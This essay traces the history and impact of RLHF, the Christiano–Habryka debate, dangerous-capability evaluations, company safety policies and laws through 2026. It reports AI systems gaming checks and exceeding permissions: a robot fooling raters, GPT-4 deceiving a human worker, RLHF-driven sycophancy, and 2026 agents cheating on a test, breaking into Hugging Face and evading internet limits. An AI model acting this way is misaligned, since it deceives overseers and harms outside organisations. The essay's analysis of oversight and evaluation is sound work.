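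Other researchers had been training machines on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano had considered using a program to imitate the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more persuasive.

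Human raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

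The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a scoring rule its staff spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in human labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing. These figures were evidence against the view that human feedback would always be too expensive.

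Some of the failures were also informative. One robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

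In mid-2017 Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford tried the method on a small language model that used the older LSTM architecture, but the results did not seem good enough to pursue on a larger scale. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, built a bigger team in 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learned reward models as a general route to AI that does what its users intend.

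*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported the team's first results with language models. With very little data, the researchers could make a model continue a text in a more positive or more descriptive style. They had less success with summarising, and described the resulting models as "smart copiers". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the Reddit project that Christiano led after Irving left for DeepMind. Christiano thought the project polished the method enough for use in products.

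Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Anyone assessing research on human feedback that year could see that the method produced better summaries and that OpenAI hoped to sell a product based on it, but not how much it would improve a general-purpose assistant or how the public would react to one.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step called supervised training. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other prompts. A single ranking of nine answers gives the reward model 36 comparisons to learn from.

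The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At full size, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and over GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The method's two final training runs for the largest model together used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. At first, the method made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would be better value than training a larger model.

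That conclusion, published in March 2022, is good evidence that this safety research had the side effect of making AI more capable. Training with human feedback had made GPT-3 much more useful for a small additional cost, and usefulness was what customers were paying for.

InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions, which is only part of being safe. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's when users asked it to be toxic.

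In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and thought it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### Habryka's case that it did harm

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, set out the case against RLHF in early 2023 in comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and therefore the main reason for ChatGPT's success. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things. Human feedback removed this obstacle to selling chatbots by giving companies much finer control over what they said.

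He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by raising OpenAI's value and partly by setting off a race between Microsoft and Google. He thought both companies were less careful than the existing AI labs, and that AI would be harder to regulate once they were committed to it.

Habryka did not accept that somebody else would soon have done the same. GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half before ChatGPT, he wrote, and no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

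Habryka said he had been warning people for about two years that RLHF would make AI easier to sell. He recalled Christiano replying that if RLHF were so commercially valuable, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it, though Habryka admitted he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected companies to adopt RLHF eventually.

### Christiano's defence

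Christiano thought that ChatGPT owed most of its success to things other than human feedback. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users instead of serving software developers, and had made it easy to try. The public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, so the first convenient chatbot was bound to cause a shock. He thought GPT-4 probably would have caused it if ChatGPT had not.

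Christiano also thought supervised training on good conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Two similar models that OpenAI had sold allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including the model outputs that raters liked best, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data.

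The InstructGPT experiments are a cleaner test and less favourable to him. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only with supervised learning 73% of the time, the same rate as for the one-point gap in the egg example. That is a clear preference, but it measures how often people liked one answer more, not how much more they liked it or would have paid for it. A company without RLHF could also have taken the money spent on comparisons and used it to buy more model answers for supervised training.

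Alternatives to RLHF appeared quickly. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), published a month after the InstructGPT paper, people wrote comments on a model's answer. The model produced several revisions, a scoring function picked the one that best followed the comments, and the researchers trained the model on the chosen revisions without reinforcement learning. In a preliminary test, models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, so RLHF gave no advantage at this task.

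Christiano named John Schulman as someone else who would have developed RLHF, and believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Christiano thought he would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up AI. Habryka wanted to see a company with no connection to Christiano's circle build its own RLHF team.

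Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work by other groups that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation and writing stories, which is some evidence of independent interest in the method. Those groups had the basic idea, but they had not shown that it could turn a very large model into a general assistant.

Christiano estimated that the harm was small. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his guess that he brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

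He also argued that a delay would have been worth less than it seemed. If developers avoided RLHF, people would keep underestimating language models and companies would spend less on them, but spending and progress would jump once somebody showed what the models could do. Christiano expected most useful safety work to come late, so he did not want to gain time early on if that made the later period faster and more chaotic. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements in the tax code so that people would dislike taxes more.

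This argument depends on its forecast that progress would catch up. If ChatGPT brought in companies and investors that would otherwise have stayed away for years, spending would not have jumped to the same level later, and most of the delay would have lasted.

### Bing's chatbot as a test

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing, and some users found it aggressive. Habryka thought the chatbot showed what companies would have had without RLHF, a product that nobody could sell. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it for a few months with the next-best method.

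Another participant thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. The chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though they were also trained without RLHF. Bing's chatbot also searched the web, and users were planting text online for it to find, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent terrible ones. If so, Christiano could be right about average quality and Habryka about what companies needed before a launch.

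Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in early 2022 without RLHF, which supports Christiano's view that chatbots were coming anyway. But Google had not given the public free access to it, and ChatGPT may have changed that decision. Google's internal plans from 2022 would be better evidence than either model's answers.

### What the two men still disagreed about

The dispute narrowed once Habryka explained what he meant by investment. He was counting spending inside companies such as Google as well as money for start-ups, and guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would then be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. He had thought Habryka meant a much larger proportional increase, such as $10 billion of new money for OpenAI alone.

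Neither man had measured the total, and another participant thought it was far too high. He suggested that the major companies could use only about $50 billion that year, which would make $10 billion a fifth of their spending.

Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2% to 5% could bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. Overall, he thought advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, so each dollar would have perhaps three to five times the usual effect. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

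These estimates cover the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would come to at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano attributed much less to RLHF, and only part of that to his own work.

Their guesses differed because they disagreed more generally about what determines how a technology develops. Christiano thought it was mostly fundamentals, such as cheaper computing and the real abilities of the models, while Habryka gave more weight to particular products and decisions. The history of other inventions supports each view in some cases. Physicists took a long time to recognise nuclear fission, for example, but made rapid progress once they had.

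### Can every cause be worth $10 billion?

Christiano had another reason to doubt large claims about any single event. AI investment in 2023 might have been higher or lower if OpenAI had never existed, Google's leaders had chosen differently, Microsoft had not invested, or the transformer had worked less well. He wrote that the causes had to explain 100% of the variance, "not 100000%". If people credit each of these with an enormous effect, the effects will add up to far more than investment could plausibly have varied.

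Habryka tried to meet this test. He guessed that investment might vary by about half of its total from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of that variation. This put the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of that amount, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

But the calculation treats effects as though they add up directly, and a later reply, apparently from Christiano himself, corrected this in Habryka's favour. Variance is the square of the typical deviation from the average. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but the sizes of their effects do not. Suppose investment typically deviates from its expected level by $100 billion. If effects simply added up, there would be room for only ten causes worth $10 billion each. With variances, there is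 room for 100:

100 × (10)² = 10,000 = (100)²

This happens because some causes push investment up while others push it down. The test still limits claims of large effects. A cause with an effect of $50 billion accounts for a quarter of the variance, so at most four causes can have effects that large.

The test is weaker still when causes depend on each other. Another participant gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each can claim the company's whole effect, so their claims add up to twice the total. RLHF and GPT-3 may be related in this way. An excellent training method would have done little for a poor model, and GPT-3 had attracted far less public attention than ChatGPT. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a long list of huge effects, but it cannot show that any particular effect is small.

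### What safety researchers gained

In 2021 OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, though few raters could check the summaries by reading the originals. Anthropic and others then replaced some of the human ratings with AI ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a successful way to train language models. Both projects used parts of RLHF to explore how people might supervise AI whose work they cannot easily judge.

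RLHF also gave researchers realistic failures to study. Some critics worried that it would hide problems by teaching models to look well behaved. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or could deliberately use weak raters and then have better-informed people check the answers to see how a model learns to mislead its supervisors.

Christiano conceded that the timing had been worse than he hoped. He had expected follow-up methods, such as having AI systems debate each other or split a task into smaller parts, to produce interesting results with models of about 7 billion parameters, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of this later work did not go well with GPT-3, so researchers could have worked on something else and waited for companies to develop RLHF. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. He thought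 the best argument that his work had done harm was that people concerned about safety had helped train large language models at all, and that RLHF mattered less.

### The limits of human approval

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviewed what had gone wrong since companies began using RLHF in GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. It separated problems that better RLHF could solve from those that would require a different method or additional safeguards.

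| Problem | Example | Could better RLHF solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters see too little | A robot hand only appears to grasp an object | Yes |
| Raters are biased or careless | Workers paid per comparison hurry through them | Yes |
| The task is too hard to judge | People checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, with no time limit | No |
| Raters can be misled | A model sounds confident when it is wrong | No |
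| People want different things | One reward model follows the majority | No |

Even honest and attentive raters can train a reward model to favour the worse action. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. The first is always worth 1. The second is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing. They therefore prefer the first in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour it, even though the second is worth 4 on average by the raters' own judgements.

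Several of these problems matter more as AI becomes more capable, because raters will understand less of what they are judging. RLHF may also make some faults worse. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it can increase sycophancy, although they consider it unclear how much of the problem it causes. Some later research on sycophancy may therefore address problems that RLHF caused or worsened, which makes it harder to count that research as a pure benefit of RLHF.

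### RLHF after 2023

Researchers soon found ways to simplify the method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model on human comparisons without reinforcement learning, which the paper described as a major practical challenge for large models. The approach still uses the comparisons, but it replaces the other two steps by using the preference formula to adjust the language model directly, so the developer does not need a separate reward model.

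Developers often do not need comparisons for mathematics and programming either, because a program can check whether an answer is right. By 2025 they relied heavily on training models with such checks to improve reasoning. This training does not help much with tasks such as giving advice, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

RLHF was still in use and under development in 2026. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that updates the reward model and the language model continually as new human choices arrive, and reports that it needs far less human data than before. The 2017 project also aimed to reduce the amount of human data needed, but by 2026 the main safety question was whether people could judge the answers at all.

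### The case in the model of leverage

RLHF is an example of a very high *a*, the chance that developers adopt a solution, but only for a method that was cheap and improved their products.

The chance *r* that the result would have come in time anyway was probably high too. Other groups already had the basic idea, and alternatives appeared within a few years, although their inventors had read OpenAI's papers. A high *r* reduces both the benefits and the harm. If Christiano's work brought RLHF forward by a year, both safety researchers and companies had it a year earlier. The work was worth doing only if the researchers made better use of that year than the companies did, and his mistake about the size of model the researchers would need suggests that they gained less from it than he had planned.

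We can learn almost nothing from RLHF about *N*, the chance of catastrophe, because everyday chatbot failures are a poor guide to how often far more capable systems would fail disastrously. We also don't know *s*, the added chance of solving the problem. RLHF largely solved how to get a language model to follow instructions, but supervising systems that people cannot evaluate remained an open problem.

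The dispute between Christiano and Habryka was mostly about *h*, the risk that research adds by speeding up AI. To convert their estimates from weeks into a probability, suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That figure is invented, like the other inputs. If *a* is increased to 1 and the other example values stay the same, the benefit before subtracting *h* is 0.0015.

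| Time by which RLHF brought advanced AI forward | Added risk, *h* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| 4 weeks | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| 8 weeks | 0.0015 | About zero |
| 16 weeks | 0.0031 | −0.0016 |

On these assumptions, the work was worth doing if Christiano's estimates are right. Its benefit and harm roughly cancel if it brought advanced AI forward by eight weeks, the figure Habryka's reasoning gives if RLHF accounts for half of his highest estimate. The answer depends just as much on *s*, the added chance of solving the problem, which Christiano and Habryka hardly discussed. If *s* were 0.1% instead of 1%, six days would be enough to cancel the benefit.

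## Whether research changes what companies and governments do

Companies adopted RLHF because it made their products better. Most safety measures take time or money and win few customers, so companies may need outside pressure before they adopt them. In a 2020 overview of ten areas of AI research, Andrew Critch described how technical researchers could add to that pressure.

### Showing that companies can meet a demand

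Critch used the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure to make AI technology produce or avoid some effect on society, such as demands that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. He thought Twitter decided to keep its civic integrity policy in response to such a demand from its own staff and from society.

A company that meets a demand shows that its competitors could meet it too, even if they have called it impossible. Researchers can show this in advance by publishing the beginnings of a solution. Legislators seldom require something that looks technically out of reach. A large company can easily maintain, honestly or not, that a demand is unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years of research away. This is harder if the technique is one year away, and harder still if it already exists. Critch considered this kind of research the most important work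 a computer scientist could do to prevent extinction. He also warned researchers not to overstate how complete their solutions were.

Such work may seem useless for years, until a scandal makes politicians willing to regulate. As an invented example, suppose that such a scandal has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that politicians soon lose interest afterward. If early research makes a method available in one year instead of ten, there are nine more years in which a scandal could lead to a rule, and a 61% chance of at least one scandal in that time.

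This approach acts on a whole industry at once, so it suits the robust agent-agnostic processes that Critch described the following year, which continue whichever company takes the next step. It is hard to test because laws will mostly require things companies already know how to do if Critch is right, but also if companies simply lobby against everything else. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking whether the method came before the demand, and which ideas passed from research into the rules.

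### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or do such harm on its own. They are the best example supporting Critch's argument, although none of the ten research areas he scored in 2020 was about them.

An evaluator chooses a kind of harm, works out the steps needed to cause it, gives the model suitable tools and sees how far the model gets. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team from the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and obtain money and other resources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that it could not do so effectively, but in one exercise it claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed,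 because a criminal or a later user may try harder.

Some of the groundwork dates from 2021. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center the same year, and its evaluation team later became METR, an independent non-profit. The field then had an idea for an institution and some people who could later staff one, but the models of 2021 were too weak for most of these tests to be of much use.

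Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, described how the tests could influence decisions. Developers would test what harm a model could do and, separately, whether it tended to do it. The results would go into a risk assessment that would inform policymakers and guide the developer's choices about training, release and security. The 21 authors included Whittlestone, Clark, Christiano, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, and several worked at the companies that would have to run the tests.

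Researchers published a specific proposal in May 2023, just as the public had become worried about AI. By then, ChatGPT had been available for six months and an open letter had called for a pause in training the largest models.

### From tests to company policies

No one is obliged to act on a test result. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied its actions to test results. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

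Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Research clearly supplied the content, since a company cannot set a limit on a model's ability to help build biological weapons without a way to test for it. Politics explains the spread of the frameworks at least as well as research does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish such frameworks.

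Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States soon set up its own. The governments were reacting to the alarm that followed ChatGPT, but they hired from the small AI safety field that existed in 2021. Geoffrey Irving, who had built up the human-feedback team at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the British institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one. Without that field, governments could still have set up the institutes, but they would have had few experienced researchers to hire.

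### From company policies to law

Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to this list and finds that the three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Start |
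|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Evaluate the models, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |

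The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, but had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those after language models became prominent, so the products are the best explanation for why the rules exist. The influence of research is clearer in the wording. The dangers listed in the act's preamble include such models copying themselves or training other models. Legislators are unlikely to have thought of this on their own, and it is close to what the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for.

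Companies also worked hard to weaken the European rules. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, reports that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. France and Germany, which had their own AI companies to protect, tried in late 2023 to replace binding duties with self-regulation, but the binding rules survived.

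Lobbying was more successful in California. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53, a milder law about transparency that he signed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, the sort of break with other companies that Critch had hoped for. But the endorsement required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework.

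New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois went further by requiring audits. According to Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal government had meanwhile relied mostly on voluntary measures.

Most of what the laws require was already normal practice at the leading companies, which fits Critch's account and the lobbying account about equally well. The accounts differ in how well they explain which subjects the laws cover. If nobody had developed tests for weapons-related or self-copying abilities, legislators reacting to ChatGPT might well have dealt only with privacy, bias and fake images. Nobody can test that guess, but influence on what the laws cover is the most plausible large effect of research here.

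A law can also copy a framework without preserving all of its effect. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 alongside its own policy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real" when it needs to. How much the law achieves therefore depends on what officials count as compliance. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices about compliance to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

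### A pledge that gave way to competition

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that dropped the pledge to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

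Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is close to what Critch and Dafoe had predicted. No finding had shown that the old safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic still recommended stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but it stopped promising to adopt them alone.

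The new policy contains both kinds of measure. Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would keep its existing protections for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. It also recommended that all developers protect models that could do the work of large research teams against theft by the most capable states, but did not commit to doing so itself. It kept the measures it could carry out alone and made the more demanding ones depend on its competitors, as one would expect where the alignment tax is high.

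Besides competition, Anthropic gave as a reason that it could not specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold. The old policy had also discouraged it from looking too closely, because declaring that a model had reached the next level would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. A more mature science of evaluation would have made it harder to dispute whether a model had crossed a threshold, so inadequate research was partly responsible for the failure.

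The pledge had also been weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being on course to cause a catastrophe. The second also let it do so if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

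Holden Karnofsky, who had written in 2022 that good research was the bottleneck, led the work on the new version. He argued that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Williams and Freund replied that if only regulation could solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it much harder.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they investigated and what they told the public.

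The idea of outside evaluators came from AI safety researchers. The decision to leave outside evaluation voluntary was political, since Trump opposed binding regulation. A government that wanted to look active could adopt the researchers' proposal without the part that would have burdened companies most.

Voluntary promises can still become requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the White House had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

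### Did tests or incidents cause the pauses?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test they were taking. In the following months OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work several times.

| Month in 2026 | Decision | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in |
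| August | Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Its own models had got into real organisations' systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused most work with tools on its most capable models | An agent evaded limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Precaution, according to its chief executive |

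Incidents explain the first three decisions better than planned tests do. Axios linked OpenAI's August pause to the break-in (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Evaluations also played some part that month. OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

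News agencies gave different accounts of why OpenAI paused training in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, the pause followed real cases of agents acting outside their intended limits.

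The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that tests influence what companies do. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because of what researchers found.

But the tests had found the same kind of fault that caused the embarrassment in July, when agents attacked targets without being asked to. A few months earlier, OpenAI's managers might have released the model with a warning. OpenAI also still had a new model to sell, because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. The tests were probably necessary for the decision, because managers would not have known about the fault without them. It is much less clear that the tests would have been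 enough without the July incident.

The incidents also complicate the case for evaluations, because the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all began in cybersecurity tests. Researchers built the tests to find out whether models were dangerous, but by running them the companies exposed real organisations to attack. In the model of leverage, *h* would have to include this kind of damage as well as the risk from faster AI.

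Researchers at METR and Redwood Research later investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR then began to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Without people who could reconstruct what the agents had done and why, the company could more easily have presented the attack as an ordinary software fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites METR's investigation when he describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective.

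### What a voluntary delay costs

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei denied any link to a security incident. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

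The delay was a real sacrifice, which Anthropic accepted nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. But the pledge would have held Anthropic back for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, whereas the company chose how long this delay would last and could bear it.

A second measure shows how much competition limited what the company would do alone. Amodei worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Mynavi News's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wanted the law to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself would voluntarily try out a 14-day wait, about a sixth to a quarter as long, during which its researchers could still use the model for safety work.

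Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that trained and ran its models, and was moving more than 100 others. In 2021 the whole field of AI safety had only a few hundred people.

### Researchers as employees and advocates

Researchers can also try to influence companies directly. A public letter from July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave its name to the idea that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei linked to the letter in a September essay that set out the same goal.

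He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that it would do the same.

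The letter may have helped change Amodei's mind, but he gave two other reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had happened. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. The letter came out in the same month as the attack, so the timing does not show how much each influenced him.

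Amodei also wrote in his essay that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, and he believed that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky had asked in 2021 what anyone would do with a delay. Amodei's answer was alignment research, so a delay is worth more when there are people able to do that research.

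In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described a "Race to the Top" in which employees help spread good practices. Many recruits had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asked each of them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He wrote that once a few had done so, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice.

This influence is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete for them. But the only evidence for it is the testimony of a chief executive whose strategy it justifies. Mowshowitz adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered. He objects, too, that a company leading this race to better safety is also racing towards superintelligence, and so pushes its competitors to do both.

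Employees had less influence over whether to keep training better models at all. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, quote a *New York Times* article about Anthropic staff who asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors did not. Amodei rejected the idea and urged them to stop listening to outside activists. Less than two weeks after the article appeared, he announced the six-week delay. The staff may have influenced him, or he may already have decided on it.

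Advocates outside the companies depend on them too. In November an unlikely group, including MIRI's Nate Soares, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges. Dan Hendrycks, another signatory, claimed that numerous AI safety groups agreed privately but feared for their relationships or future funding. If he is right, the close ties with companies that help researchers get their methods adopted also make it harder for them to criticise those companies.

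### Letting outsiders in

The arrival of outside evaluators is the clearest test of Critch's argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that broad outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Critch expected companies to make this sort of claim when a technique is missing. On 12 September Amodei promised to let evaluators in, and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

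The incidents and Amodei's alarm about the pace of progress explain the change, rather than any research breakthrough in those eight months. But the company could act within about five weeks only because METR already existed and had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. METR grew out of a group founded in 2021 and was ready when the pressure came, much as in the example of the scandal and the nine years.

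When a company promises outside evaluators access to its models, the terms of that access matter as much as the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data.

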